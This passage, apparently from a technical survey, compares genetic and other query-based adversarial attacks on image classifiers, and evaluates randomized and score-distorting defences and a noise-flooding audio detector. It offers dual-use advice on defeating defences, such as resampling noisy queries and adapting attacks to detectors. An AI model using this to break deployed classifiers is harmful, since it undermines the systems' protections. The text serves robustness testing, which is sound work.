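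Taking more samples per evaluation can make a search slower. *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (Qian, Bian and colleagues, 2018) shows this on LeadingOnes, a test problem that counts the ones before the first zero in a string of n bits. The noise flips one random bit before each evaluation. A simple evolutionary algorithm then takes exponential time without resampling, polynomial time with roughly n⁴ log n samples per evaluation, and exponential time again with n⁵ or more. Near the solution, the noise can lower the correct string's average score below a neighbour's, so a very precise average almost always ranks the two in the wrong order. An attacker faces the same risk whenever a better average score doesn't reliably mean the attack is closer to success.

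Larger populations can also help. Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024), in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, studied OneMax, which counts the ones in a string of n bits. They prove that a search producing a number of children proportional to log n in each round can tolerate noise in a constant share of evaluations while slowing by at most a constant factor. A search producing one child per round tolerates only about one noisy evaluation every n/log n rounds. Their noise alters the input before scoring, as some defences do, but it flips only a few bits, whereas a defence may change every pixel.

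Friedrich and colleagues found that recombination helps on OneMax when the noise is very strong. An elitist algorithm that uses only mutation cannot find the solution in polynomial time, but the compact genetic algorithm can. The compact algorithm records how common a one is at each position across a large virtual population, so every child mixes all the population's members. GenAttack, with six candidates, mixes far less. Polynomial time also does not guarantee success within a fixed number of evaluations. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Solving Unconstrained, Constrained and Multi-objective Noisy Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2021) reports experiments in which the compact genetic algorithm was among several that failed within such a limit.

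Theoretical papers differ on whether to re-evaluate the elite. Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova do so in every round, to stop a lucky score from blocking progress. But Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, prove that on LeadingOnes a simple elitist algorithm tolerates far more noise if it keeps the elite's first score. Their explanation is that mutation usually changes fitness more than noise does, so a truly better child soon overtakes an inflated score, while each re-evaluation adds another chance of error. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) reached a similar result and found that re-evaluation works better if a child must beat the elite by a minimum margin.

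In the example above, the noise is much larger than the differences between candidates, so the condition that favours stored scores does not hold. *Bandit-Based Random Mutation Hill-Climbing* (2016) describes a compromise in which the best candidate is re-evaluated each round and its scores are averaged. This stops a candidate from remaining the elite because of one lucky score, but it does little to make the ranking more accurate. Even if the attacker knew the elite's fitness exactly, 42% of the time a single query would still misrank a child whose fitness differs from it by 0.1, so the children need repeated queries too.

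A simple calculation shows how the options compare. Suppose an attacker has 160 queries and always replaces the current candidate with the child that scores best. Mutation changes true fitness with a standard deviation s of 0.1, and σ is 0.5 as before. The expected change per generation is

average effect of mutation + eₙ · s² / √(s² + σ²/M)

where eₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal values (1.16 for five children). Over all 160 queries, the totals are:

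| Use of the 160 queries | Mutation neutral on average | Mutation lowers fitness by 0.03 on average |
|---|---|---|
| 32 generations, 5 children, 1 query each | +0.73 | −0.23 |
| 8 generations, 5 children, 4 queries each | +0.35 | +0.11 |
| 1 generation, 5 children, 32 queries each | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| 1 generation, 160 children, 1 query each | +0.05 | +0.02 |

Repeating each measurement wastes queries if mutation is harmless on average, because ranking errors then cancel out over many generations. But the average mutation can do harm on a curved loss. In that case, a search that measures each candidate only once gets worse over time, and a few repeats work best. A tester could try 1, 4, 16 and 64 repeats on separate tuning images. *Optimal resampling for the noisy OneMax problem* (2016) shows that the best number of repeats grows with the problem's dimension, so a number tuned on small images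 may be too low for large ones. Adaptive sampling can save queries by measuring every child a few times and repeating only the close comparisons.

### GenAttack against total variance minimisation

Total variance minimisation randomly drops about half of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest by solving a denoising problem, so the classifier receives a different reconstruction at every query. To handle this randomness, Alzantot and colleagues queried each candidate 32 times and used the average log margin as its fitness. The defence is slow, so they tested it only on CIFAR-10.

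Against total variance minimisation, the attack succeeded on 70% of images at ε = 0.15. The median successful run evaluated 5,888 candidates with 32 queries each, for a total of 188,416 queries. Against JPEG compression at the same ε, the median was 3,541 queries. Total variance minimisation thus required 1.7 times as many candidate evaluations but 53 times as many queries, mostly because of resampling. At $2.40 per thousand queries, the price that Ilyas and colleagues cite, an attack on one image would cost about $450.

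The median also exceeds the 100,000-query limit that Alzantot and colleagues state for CIFAR-10, so in this experiment the limit presumably applied to the number of candidates, not queries. They report no results for other numbers of repeats. Fewer repeats might have required fewer queries overall, as in the calculation above.

This defence also reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 80% to 40%, although retraining on transformed images can recover some of the loss. The attack therefore achieved its 70% success rate against a model that already misclassified most ordinary images.

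### Deciding whether an attack has succeeded

With random scores, a classifier may return the target label on one query and another label on the next for the same image. Alzantot and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier returned the target label three times in a row. A single check of this kind is fairly strict, since an image with a 20% chance of producing the target label on each query passes 0.8% of the time.

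An attack that repeats the check in every generation has many chances to pass by luck. The median successful run lasted about 1,177 generations. The following figures assume one check per generation, with three new draws each time:

| Chance of the target label per query | Passes one check | Passes at least one of 100 | Passes at least one of 1,177 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 0.03% | 3% | 29% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 69% |
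| 20% | 0.8% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 12.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The first row shows what could happen with no attack. A classifier that is wrong 60% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over nine wrong classes returns each of them on 6.7% of queries. An unaltered image would then pass at least once in 29% of runs of this length. Real errors cluster on certain images and classes, and Alzantot and colleagues do not say how often they ran the check, so these numbers are not enough to correct the 70% figure. Even so, the criterion can pass images that rarely produce the target.

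When the search ends, the tester saves the image, queries the defended model another 100 times, and reports how often it returns the target. Queries used to select the image should not count, because their random draws may have favoured it. If the image fails and the search resumes, each repeat of this test adds another chance of passing by luck, so the tester should set the number of tests in advance. Querying the model 100 times with the original image gives a baseline.

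The share of queries that return the target label is also more informative than the average score. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) describes success as fooling the model in most of its runs, but its formal definition requires only that the model's average output be wrong. These criteria can disagree. Suppose a two-class model gives the target a probability of 0.98 on 40% of queries for image A and 0.40 on the rest, but always gives it 0.60 for image B. Image A has the higher average probability (0.63) and the higher average log margin (1.31, compared with 0.41 for B), yet it produces the target label on only 40% of queries, whereas B always does. An attack that averages log margins would therefore keep image A, the less reliable of the two, however many times it queried each one.

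### Random noise in the input

Three more recent defences add noise to the input, add noise to the network's hidden layers, or distort the scores in a fixed way. Their developers tested gradient estimators and random search, but no genetic attack:

| Defence | Gradient estimators | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Random input noise | NES, ZO-signSGD, Bandit | Square Attack, SignHunter, SimBA, ECO |
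| Random feature noise | NES | Square Attack, SignHunter |
| Gradient confusion | Bandit | Square Attack, SignHunter, BruSLe |

NES is the natural evolution strategies attack of Ilyas and colleagues. Bandit improves on it by reusing information from earlier estimates, and SignHunter flips the signs of parts of the perturbation. The tests of feature noise also included two attacks that use only labels.

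Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add normally distributed noise of standard deviation ν to every input. Their theory depends on the ratio ν/μ, where μ is the size of the attacker's own change between two queries. For gradient estimators, they prove an upper bound on the number of queries that is proportional to (ν/μ + 0.71)². A ratio of 1 raises this bound 5.8-fold compared with no noise, and a ratio of 20 raises it about 860-fold. For random search, they prove that

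P(wrong decision) ≤ 2L₀ν√d / |h|

where h is the true change in the loss, d is the number of input values and L₀ limits how steep the loss can be. Both results are upper bounds on the harm to the attacker. They show that weak noise does little, but they do not prove that strong noise works, so the case for the defence rests on experiments.

GenAttack's settings appear to be weak against random noise because mutations shrink during the run. With ε = 0.05, the typical mutation per value, αε√(ρ/3), is 0.0082 at the start of an ImageNet run and 0.0014 once annealing has finished. With noise of 0.02, the ratio of noise to mutation rises from about 2.4 to 15. GenAttack's coarse grid partly compensates for this, but a tester facing random noise should still keep mutation stronger for longer.

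Qin and colleagues tested whether resampling defeats the defence. The attacks were untargeted, with ε = 0.05, ν = 0.02 and a total of 10,000 queries per image:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1 query | CIFAR-10, average of 10 | ImageNet, 1 query | ImageNet, average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 51.6% | 55.7% | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| Bandit | 30.4% | 45.7% | 39.6% | 51.0% |
| SignHunter | 63.3% | 80.9% | 46.8% | 56.9% |
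| Square Attack | 69.9% | 87.9% | 64.7% | 82.9% |
| ECO | 28.0% | 20.7% | 33.4% | 30.8% |

Resampling helped Square Attack a lot, although it left only a tenth as many queries for new candidates. It hardly helped NES, partly because the test used a step μ of only 0.001. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, with ν and μ both at 0.01, NES almost never failed. An evaluator who keeps an attack's default step can therefore badly overestimate this defence.

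Qin and colleagues argue that averaging has limited benefit for the attacker, because their upper bound on the attacker's error stays above zero however many queries the attacker averages. But an upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so the error could still be zero. Averaging does reveal a smoothed version of the classifier instead of the original, but this offers little protection because the attacker wants to fool the randomised classifier.

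In their main comparison, Qin and colleagues tuned both μ and the number of repeats for each attack. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary images and the success rate of whichever of the seven attacks did best:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Best attack | ImageNet accuracy | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 100% | 74.9% | 100% |
| Random noise, ν = 0.02 | 93.6% | 95.0% | 73.0% | 89.9% |
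| Noise of 0.05 after training on noisy images | 92.4% | 62.2% | 71.2% | 85.4% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 52.4% | 61.6% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 87.4% | 27.0% | 58.2% | 61.4% |

Random noise alone gave little protection against the best attack. It helped more when combined with adversarial training, but the combination lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on ImageNet, mostly because of the adversarial training.

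### Random noise inside the network

Nguyen and colleagues add noise to a network's hidden layers. They argue that noise works best where it changes the attacker's loss a lot without changing many correct labels, and that later layers often give a better trade-off between these two effects than the input does.

Their theory describes how often a search misjudges a step. If the loss is roughly linear, the attacker's step and the defence's noise both change it by normally distributed amounts. Let r be the variance of the noise in the measured difference divided by the variance that the attacker's steps cause. The chance of a wrong decision is then

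P(wrong) = arctan(√r) / π

This gives an error rate of 25% for r = 1, 40% for r = 10 and 47% for r = 100. The rate levels off at 50%, where the attacker is guessing. Averaging M queries divides r by M, so averaging ten queries at r = 100 would reduce the error rate from 47% to 40%.

If the noise leaves the classifier's average output unchanged, as the theory assumes, and success is defined by that average, then every adversarial example for the original classifier also works on the defended one. The defence makes these examples harder for a search to find but doesn't remove them. An evaluator who has the model's weights can look for them by running projected gradient descent with the noise switched off.

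Nguyen and colleagues set the noise in each defence to cause a similar loss of accuracy, which makes the comparison fairer. With a loss of about 2 percentage points on ImageNet, the share of images still classified correctly after Square Attack with 10,000 queries was:

| Classifier | No defence | Input noise | Feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 39.8% | 41.5% |
| VGG19 | 0.0% | 17.8% | 22.2% |
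| DeiT | 0.0% | 66.0% | 69.0% |
| ViT | 0.0% | 60.9% | 62.9% |

Both kinds of noise helped, and feature noise was slightly better. The advantage was much larger for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, where 58.4% of images survived with feature noise and 27.1% with input noise.

Resampling removed much of this protection. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, Square Attack with 1,000 queries left 54.5% of images correctly classified under feature noise. Averaging ten queries per candidate reduced this to 37.3% with the same 1,000 queries in total, and to 21.1% with 10,000. For input noise, the corresponding figures were 52.9%, 35.0% and 13.3%. NES left more than 90% of images correctly classified in the same tests, so an evaluator who used only NES would have missed most of the weakness.

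### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* describes a defence that adds no randomness, so an attacker cannot average its distortion away by resampling. For each input, the defence computes how the gap between the top two classes depends on the image. It then searches for slightly different scores that would mislead the attacker about which way to change the image, without changing the top label. On ImageNet, it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores before rescaling them to add up to 1.

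If θ is the angle between the true gradient and the gradient that the altered scores imply, a random search with very small steps makes a wrong decision with probability at least θ/180°. The measured angles on ImageNet images ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°. Many were near 50°, which gives a minimum error probability of about 28%. On CIFAR-10 the average was about 25° to 28°. Because these angles are all below 90°, the altered scores slow the search but still point it partly in the right direction. The lower bound on errors also weakens as steps get larger, which could favour a genetic attack with strong mutation.

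The main tests allowed untargeted attacks only 1,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 classifier at ε = 0.05, Square Attack had these success rates:

| Defence | Success | Accuracy lost, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | – |
| Random noise in the input | 80.5% | 1 |
| Random noise in the logits | 64.1% | 0.6 |
| Random scaling of the logits | 47.3% | 0 |
| AAA, an earlier fixed distortion of the scores | 43.4% | 0.1 |
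| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | 0 |

The defence keeps its accuracy by construction, but it makes the scores less reliable for users. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to an image's scores added up to 0.58 on average, about five times as much as with random input noise. This average exceeds the limit of 0.5 that the method sets for each image, perhaps because of the rescaling afterwards. Classification also takes about 15% longer.

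The adaptive tests are weak. On a vision transformer, Square Attack with ten averaged queries succeeded on 24.0% of images, and a version that reverses direction when progress stalls succeeded on 30.1%. The ordinary attack did better, succeeding on 33.8% in the main test of the same classifier, assuming all three used the same perturbation limit. Averaging could not have helped, because the defence is deterministic and returns the same scores each time it is given the same image. It only reduced the number of different images the attack could try from 1,000 to 100.

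Stronger tests would exploit what the defence doesn't change. It doesn't alter any labels, so label-only attacks are unaffected, and an evaluator with the weights can attack the original classifier directly. A targeted genetic attack would also be informative, because the defence distorts the gap between the top two classes, whereas a targeted attack on ImageNet starts by raising the score of a class that may not be among the 20 whose scores are altered.

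### Noise flooding as a detector

Randomness can also help detect attacks. In *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018) add increasingly loud random noise to a recording until a keyword classifier changes its answer. The noise level at that point is the recording's flooding score. Ordinary speech usually tolerates more noise than an adversarial example, so a low score suggests an attack.

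Rajaratnam and Kalita tested this method on 1,672 examples from the genetic keyword attack of Alzantot and colleagues, excluding 128 of the original 1,800 that had failed to change the classifier's answer. They measured flooding scores with unfiltered noise and with noise in four frequency bands, then trained a tree-based classifier on the five scores to detect attacks. On 856 adversarial and 900 ordinary clips, it detected 93.5% of the attacks, and 91.8% of the clips it flagged were attacks. Unfiltered noise alone did nearly as well, with 93.1% and 89.8%.

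These figures imply that the detector flagged about 8% of ordinary clips. If one clip in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would raise about 85 false alarms for each attack it caught. It also has to run the classifier many times per clip, because it raises the noise in small steps and repeats the process for each band.

As in the earlier tests of compression and filtering, the attack ran without the detector, and Rajaratnam and Kalita acknowledge that their results do not establish security against more complex attacks. A genetic attack that stops at its first success produces examples with a small margin, which a little noise can undo. An adaptive version would keep searching after the first success and, as with the compression detectors, use the lowest log margin over several versions of the clip as fitness. These versions would be the clip without added noise and five copies at the detector's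 noise threshold, one for each kind of noise, so each candidate would take six queries. The tester would then run the complete detector on the finished clips with fresh noise.

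## Comparing genetic attacks with other attacks at equal budgets

Genetic attacks have succeeded against most of the models and defences described so far, but another search method might have fooled the same models with fewer queries, or succeeded on images where the genetic attack failed. A tester choosing an attack needs to know which one finds the most adversarial examples within the available budget.

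### Counting failures as well as successes

To compare two attacks fairly, the tester runs both on the same trained model and images, with the same target classes and ε. The tester counts every query the model receives and stops both attacks at the same budget. A plot of the share of images broken against the number of queries shows which attack has broken more at each budget. Images that an attack never breaks stay in the total, so its curve levels off below 100%.

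Many papers give only a success rate and the median number of queries over successful runs. That median can favour the weaker attack. In an invented example, two attacks try the same ten images with a budget of 10,000 queries each. Attack A breaks four images. Attack B breaks the same four with fewer queries each time, and then breaks five harder ones:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries for each success | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 80, 150, 250, 350, 1,500, 2,500, 4,000, 6,000, 9,000 |
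| Success within 500 queries | 40% | 40% |
| Success within 5,000 queries | 40% | 70% |
| Success within 10,000 queries | 40% | 90% |
| Median over successes | 250 | 1,500 |
| Median over all ten images | above 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Mean, counting each failure as 10,000 | 6,100 | 3,383 |

B is at least as good on every image, yet its median over successes is six times as high.

The same thing happens in real experiments. Roith and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 by changing an image's frequency components, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Consensus-based optimisation succeeded on only 19.6% of images, compared with 68.7% for natural evolution strategies. Its successful runs used a mean of 1,175 queries, about a third of the 3,418 used by natural evolution strategies. Over all runs, including failures, its mean was higher, at 8,243 queries compared with 5,443. These overall means still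 understate the queries needed, especially for the method that fails more often, because a failed run would have needed more than 10,000.

Using the same images also lets a tester compare the attacks image by image. Two attacks that each break 180 of 200 images have equal success rates, but if they fail on different images, running both breaks all 200.

### Five attacks on the same networks

Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks*, ran GenAttack and four other score-based attacks on ResNet-50 classifiers. For each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they attacked one normally trained network and one adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, they used ten correctly classified images from each class and targeted all nine wrong classes for each image, for a total of 900 attacks per method at each ε. On ImageNet,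 they ran 160 or 200 attacks per setting, with random images and targets. The budget was 3,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 15,000 on ImageNet. For the four existing attacks, they used the public code with its developers' recommended settings.

Square Attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes, one pixel wide, in which each colour value moves by +ε or −ε. In each step it picks a random square, sets each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, and queries the model. It keeps the square only if the loss falls. The squares shrink as the attack proceeds. QuEry Attack, which uses a similar schedule, begins with squares that cover 10% of the image and halves their area eight times, with the first halving after 40 queries and the last after 32,000. On a 299 × 299 image, the side of the square falls from about 95 pixels to 6.

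The Parsimonious attack starts with every value at −ε. It divides the image into blocks and switches a block to +ε whenever this lowers the loss, then continues with smaller blocks.

The Frank-Wolfe attack estimates gradients from random directions and adds momentum. The fifth attack, which Ughi and colleagues designed, uses an optimiser called BOBYQA. It queries small changes to a group of blocks, fits a linear model to the results, and moves to the point within ε that the model predicts is best.

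The following success rates show how the three strongest attacks compared:

| Training, dataset and ε | Queries | Square | Parsimonious | BOBYQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 1,000 | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 3,000 | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| Adversarial, ImageNet, 0.1 | 15,000 | 7% | 33% | 24% |

GenAttack had the lowest success rate of the five attacks in every setting except ImageNet at ε = 0.1, where it did better than Frank-Wolfe. Ughi and colleagues plot its results as curves without giving the numbers in their text, but its rank puts it below every figure in the table.

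Square Attack generally had the highest success rate on networks with ordinary training. On ImageNet, its success rate averaged 4.5 percentage points higher than the Parsimonious attack's. At the smallest ε there, however, both the Parsimonious and BOBYQA attacks outperformed it, with BOBYQA succeeding 1.42 times as often.

Some of these gaps are too small to rank the attacks. The 900 CIFAR-10 attacks reuse 100 images, so they carry less information than 900 independent attacks would, and a difference between 25% and 29% could be chance. The difference between 7% and 33% on ImageNet is much too large to be chance.

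### Why extreme values may help

Square Attack and the Parsimonious attack test only perturbations of −ε and +ε. When the loss is roughly linear, the best perturbation lies at these extremes, so skipping the values in between does not weaken the attacks.

They also take much larger steps, since switching a value from −ε to +ε moves it by 2ε. GenAttack's mutations on ImageNet initially move a value by up to 0.4ε in either direction and by 0.2ε on average, a tenth as far.

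Moving neighbouring values together adds to the advantage. Suppose 100 neighbouring values all have the same slope g. Switching them together from −ε to +ε changes the loss by

100 · 2ε · g = 200εg

If GenAttack instead mutates each of them independently, the effects partly cancel, and the typical change is

√100 · (0.4ε / √3) · g ≈ 2.3εg

The switch is about 87 times as effective when it goes in the right direction. Otherwise, the attack rejects it and wastes one query. GenAttack's coarse grid recovers part of this advantage on ImageNet.

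Gradient-based attacks also tend to push changes to the limits of the allowed range. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 adversarial examples made with AutoAttack and found that 70.43% of the changes were exactly +ε or −ε.

A more direct test keeps the optimiser fixed and changes only the values it may use. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud did this in 2019 with a simplified version of CMA-ES, in untargeted attacks on ImageNet at ε = 0.05. Roith and colleagues reproduce the results:

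| Classifier | Median queries, any value | Median queries, ±ε only | Mean queries, any value | Mean queries, ±ε only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 189 | 20 | 533 | 424 |
| ResNet-50 | 95 | 20 | 263 | 417 |
| VGG-16 | 55 | 2 | 174 | 211 |

Restricting the search to extreme values made the typical attack far quicker. But on two of the three classifiers, attacks took longer on average and failed more often, so the restriction seems to help most on easy images and may hinder the search on hard ones.

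Extreme values also don't fully explain the results of Ughi and colleagues. The BOBYQA attack can use any value within ε, yet it came close to the other two attacks and beat Square Attack at small ε. Square Attack and the Parsimonious attack both use only extreme values, but one succeeded almost five times as often as the other on the adversarially trained ImageNet network.

In a further experiment, Ughi and colleagues stopped the attacks from using squares and blocks. Each attack could change only the 1,000 pixels of each CIFAR-10 image that differed most from their neighbours, and had to change them one at a time. Square Attack lost its lead, matching the Parsimonious attack at large ε and falling behind at 0.05, while the BOBYQA attack did best at smaller ε. Ughi and colleagues left out GenAttack because of its earlier results, so the experiment does not show how it performs when its rivals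 cannot use blocks.

### Possible objections to GenAttack's low ranking

The query budgets were arguably too small for GenAttack on ImageNet. Alzantot and colleagues report a median of 11,081 queries at ε = 0.05, or about 13,300 counting every call to the model. With a cap of 15,000, many attacks would stop shortly before they succeeded. GenAttack was slower than the other attacks on ImageNet, but the experiment did not measure how often it would succeed with a million queries.

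The objection is weaker on CIFAR-10, where the cap of 3,000 queries is almost four times GenAttack's published median of 804. The settings are a more likely problem there. The CIFAR-10 command published with GenAttack's code gives mutations about a quarter as strong as those in the GenAttack paper. Ughi and colleagues say they used the developers' suggested settings but do not list them, so they may have tested this weaker version.

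The attacks also searched over different noise patterns. Ughi and colleagues write that GenAttack ties together random sets of pixels, which produces fine-grained noise, but the released code uses its coarse grid on ImageNet, which produces smooth noise. Neither pattern matches the sharp-edged blocks of Square Attack and the Parsimonious attack. The ranking therefore compares complete attacks, each with its own noise pattern and step sizes. It can help a tester choose among existing programs, but it cannot show that genetic search is worse than random search.

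Separating the two would require a genetic algorithm that uses the same stripes and squares as Square Attack. QuEry Attack is close to this because it borrows both from Square Attack, and its crossover only exchanges pixels, so the pixel values stay at the extremes.

### QuEry Attack against Square Attack

Lapid and colleagues compared the two attacks on 200 images per classifier, with up to 84,000 queries on ImageNet and 42,000 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at ε = 6/255 they were about equal. On CIFAR-10 at the same ε, the results were mixed:

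| Classifier | QuEry success | QuEry median queries | Square success | Square median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 91.0% | 428 | 95.5% | 776 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.0% | 565 | 87.0% | 449 |
| VGG-16-BN | 95.5% | 741 | 88.5% | 890 |

On ResNet-50, Square Attack has the lower median but failed on 26 images, while QuEry Attack failed on two. If the medians cover only successful attacks, they have the same flaw as in the invented example. On Inception-v3, QuEry Attack has the lower median and more failures.

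Square Attack seems to have run poorly in this experiment. A larger ε permits every change that a smaller one does, so it should never make an attack less successful. Yet Square Attack's success rate fell from 95.5% at ε = 6/255 to 89.5% at 24/255 on the CIFAR-10 Inception-v3 model, and from 93% at 60/255 to 86% at 80/255 on MNIST.

Other experiments also suggest that Square Attack can do much better than Lapid and colleagues report. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 at ε = 12/255, they report 87% success in untargeted attacks with up to 42,000 queries. Ughi and colleagues report 97% on the same architecture at nearly the same ε, in targeted attacks with only 1,000 queries. On an ImageNet Inception-v3, Lapid and colleagues report 95.5% at ε = 12/255, while the original Square Attack paper reports 99.7% at ε = 0.05 with 10,000 queries. Differences between the trained networks might explain part of the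 CIFAR-10 gap, but a fault in the settings or library code is a more likely cause. QuEry Attack's lead on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence for genetic search.

The comparison also includes AdversarialPSO, a particle swarm attack. Because of technical difficulties, Lapid and colleagues ran it only on the models for which its code was written and copied the figures into the rows for the other classifiers, which is why its results on Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN are identical.

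QuEry Attack also succeeded against two adversarially trained models, on 85% of images for a CIFAR-10 model at ε = 12/255 (median 487 queries) and 93.5% for an ImageNet model at ε = 6/255 (median 1,187 queries). But RobustBench, the public collection that supplied both models, evaluates CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and ImageNet models at 4/255. Success at a limit 50% higher does not refute the robustness claimed for these models. Lapid and colleagues reused their earlier 200 images and do not say whether the robust models classified all of them correctly before the attack, so images that were already misclassified could have counted as successes.

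### Genetic algorithms against other population methods

The August 2026 study by Zarzecki and Arabas compared its genetic algorithm with six other optimisers, using the same population size and number of rounds for all of them. Four of the six are forms of differential evolution, which creates candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third. The grey wolf optimiser moves candidates towards the current leaders, and INFO moves them using weighted averages. The success rates below are for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, with different weights for the penalty on large changes:

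| Method | No penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 24.7% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Differential evolution | 28.6% | 49.4% | 48.1% |
| JADE | 27.3% | 53.3% | 44.2% |
| SADE | 28.6% | 33.8% | 35.1% |
| SHADE | 26.0% | 57.1% | 37.7% |
| Grey wolf optimiser | 1.3% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| INFO | 26.0% | 23.4% | 20.8% |

The genetic algorithm ranks first with a penalty weight of 1 but sixth with no penalty or a weight of 100, so a comparison at only one weight could have made genetic search look either strong or weak.

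The samples are also small. Zarzecki and Arabas describe 100 runs per image, but the CIFAR-10 success rates are all multiples of 1/77 and the ImageNet rates are multiples of 1/20. This suggests that they used about 77 CIFAR-10 images and 20 ImageNet images. On ImageNet at ε = 0.1 and a weight of 0.1, the success rates of 90% for the genetic algorithm and 80% for differential evolution would then differ by two images.

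The query counts may also be mislabeled. The paper labels one column as queries until the first success, but many entries are exactly 1.0, which would mean that the first candidate tested always succeeded. The entries make more sense as rounds of 500 candidates, in which case the genetic algorithm's average of 11.9 in the middle column of the table would be about 6,000 queries.

The 2026 comparison by Zarzecki and Arabas did not include Square Attack. In tests by Ughi and colleagues, Square Attack succeeded in 97% of cases within 1,000 queries, although those attacks were targeted, which is harder, and used half the ε. The network was also different. The 2026 comparison therefore ranks general-purpose optimisers with default settings, none of which performed as well as a specialised attack.

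Echim, Preda and colleagues (2025) compare a genetic attack with Square Attack in *IGAff*. Their Affine Genetic Attack combines random noise with affine transformations, such as rotating, stretching or shifting the image. A second attack applies random affine transformations without a genetic algorithm. They tested both attacks on three image datasets and four classifiers, including two transformers. They reported an improvement of up to 8.82% over similar methods.

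That figure is the largest improvement, not the average. Affine transformations also make it difficult to compare the attacks at equal ε. Shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some pixel values by the full range from 0 to 1, although a person may barely notice. Square Attack cannot change a pixel that much when ε is small. A fair test would have to limit both attacks by the same measure of visible change, or let Square Attack use the same affine transformations.

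A genetic attack can also rank first because the attacks it is compared with are weak. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) tests a genetic attack on MNIST networks that represent their weights as probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. The attack uses tournaments of two and crossover, and it reduced accuracy more than the other attacks in every reported case. The other attacks were all versions of the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. An attack that improves its candidates over many generations should beat a single step, so the result does not show how the genetic attack would compare with projected gradient descent or Square Attack.

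### Recent benchmarks of score-based attacks

Roith and colleagues collected results for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05 with 10,000 queries per image. The table below adds an estimate of the mean with each failure counted as 10,000 queries, assuming that the published means cover only successes:

| Attack | Failures | Median queries | Mean over successes | Mean with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
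| Square Attack | 0.3% | 24 | 197 | 226 |
| Consensus-based optimisation | 1.5% | 120 | 417 | 561 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 95 | 471 | 566 |
| CMA-ES | 0.8% | 259 | 630 | 705 |
| (1+1) strategy, Cauchy noise | 2.7% | 63 | 510 | 766 |
| Parsimonious attack | 1.5% | 237 | 722 | 861 |
| Natural evolution strategies | 1.6% | 1,072 | 1,388 | 1,510 |

Square Attack performs best on every measure. The (1+1) strategy has a much lower median than CMA-ES but fails more than three times as often, so counting failures reverses their order. Roith and colleagues ran consensus-based optimisation and natural evolution strategies themselves and took the other results from earlier papers, so the attacks were not all tested on the same images.

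None of these seven attacks is a genetic algorithm with crossover. Square Attack and the (1+1) strategy improve a single candidate, the Parsimonious attack switches blocks of one image, and consensus-based optimisation averages its candidates. Among the attacks compared above, GenAttack, QuEry Attack, the attack on Bayesian networks and the genetic algorithm of Zarzecki and Arabas use crossover. Echim and colleagues call their attack a genetic algorithm, but the noise and affine transformations they emphasise are forms of mutation. Differential evolution also has a step called crossover, in which a new candidate takes some values from an existing one, but researchers usually treat the method as a separate family.

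QuEry Attack's median of 22 queries, at almost the same limit, would put it near the top of the table, but the median is that low mostly because the attack starts from stripes.

Another experiment by Roith and colleagues suggests that how the squares are used matters more than the search method. When consensus-based optimisation adjusted the positions and sizes of 50 squares, it failed on 20.9% of Inception-v3 images. When it instead added random squares, as Square Attack does, it failed on 1.2%, with a mean of 227 queries per success. Square Attack was still slightly better, failing on 0.3% with a mean of 197 queries.

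They also tested whether the candidates benefited from one another. In 50 attacks, letting the candidates move towards their weighted average took fewer queries on average than letting each search alone. This comparison resembles the crossover ablation that genetic attacks lack, but averaging, unlike crossover, pulls values away from the extremes when candidates disagree.

Square Attack has low median query counts, but a minority of images take far more queries. In the September 2026 tests by Krone and colleagues, it needed a mean of 221 queries on Inception-v3, about seven times its median. The hardest 5% of images needed a mean of 2,779 and accounted for roughly 60% of all queries. Krone and colleagues' own attack, RIBA, needed significantly fewer queries on difficult images. It also had a lower median than Square Attack on a vision transformer, which they attribute to Square Attack's use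 of stripes designed for convolutional networks. An attack that is slower on typical images may therefore be a useful fallback for images that Square Attack fails to break.

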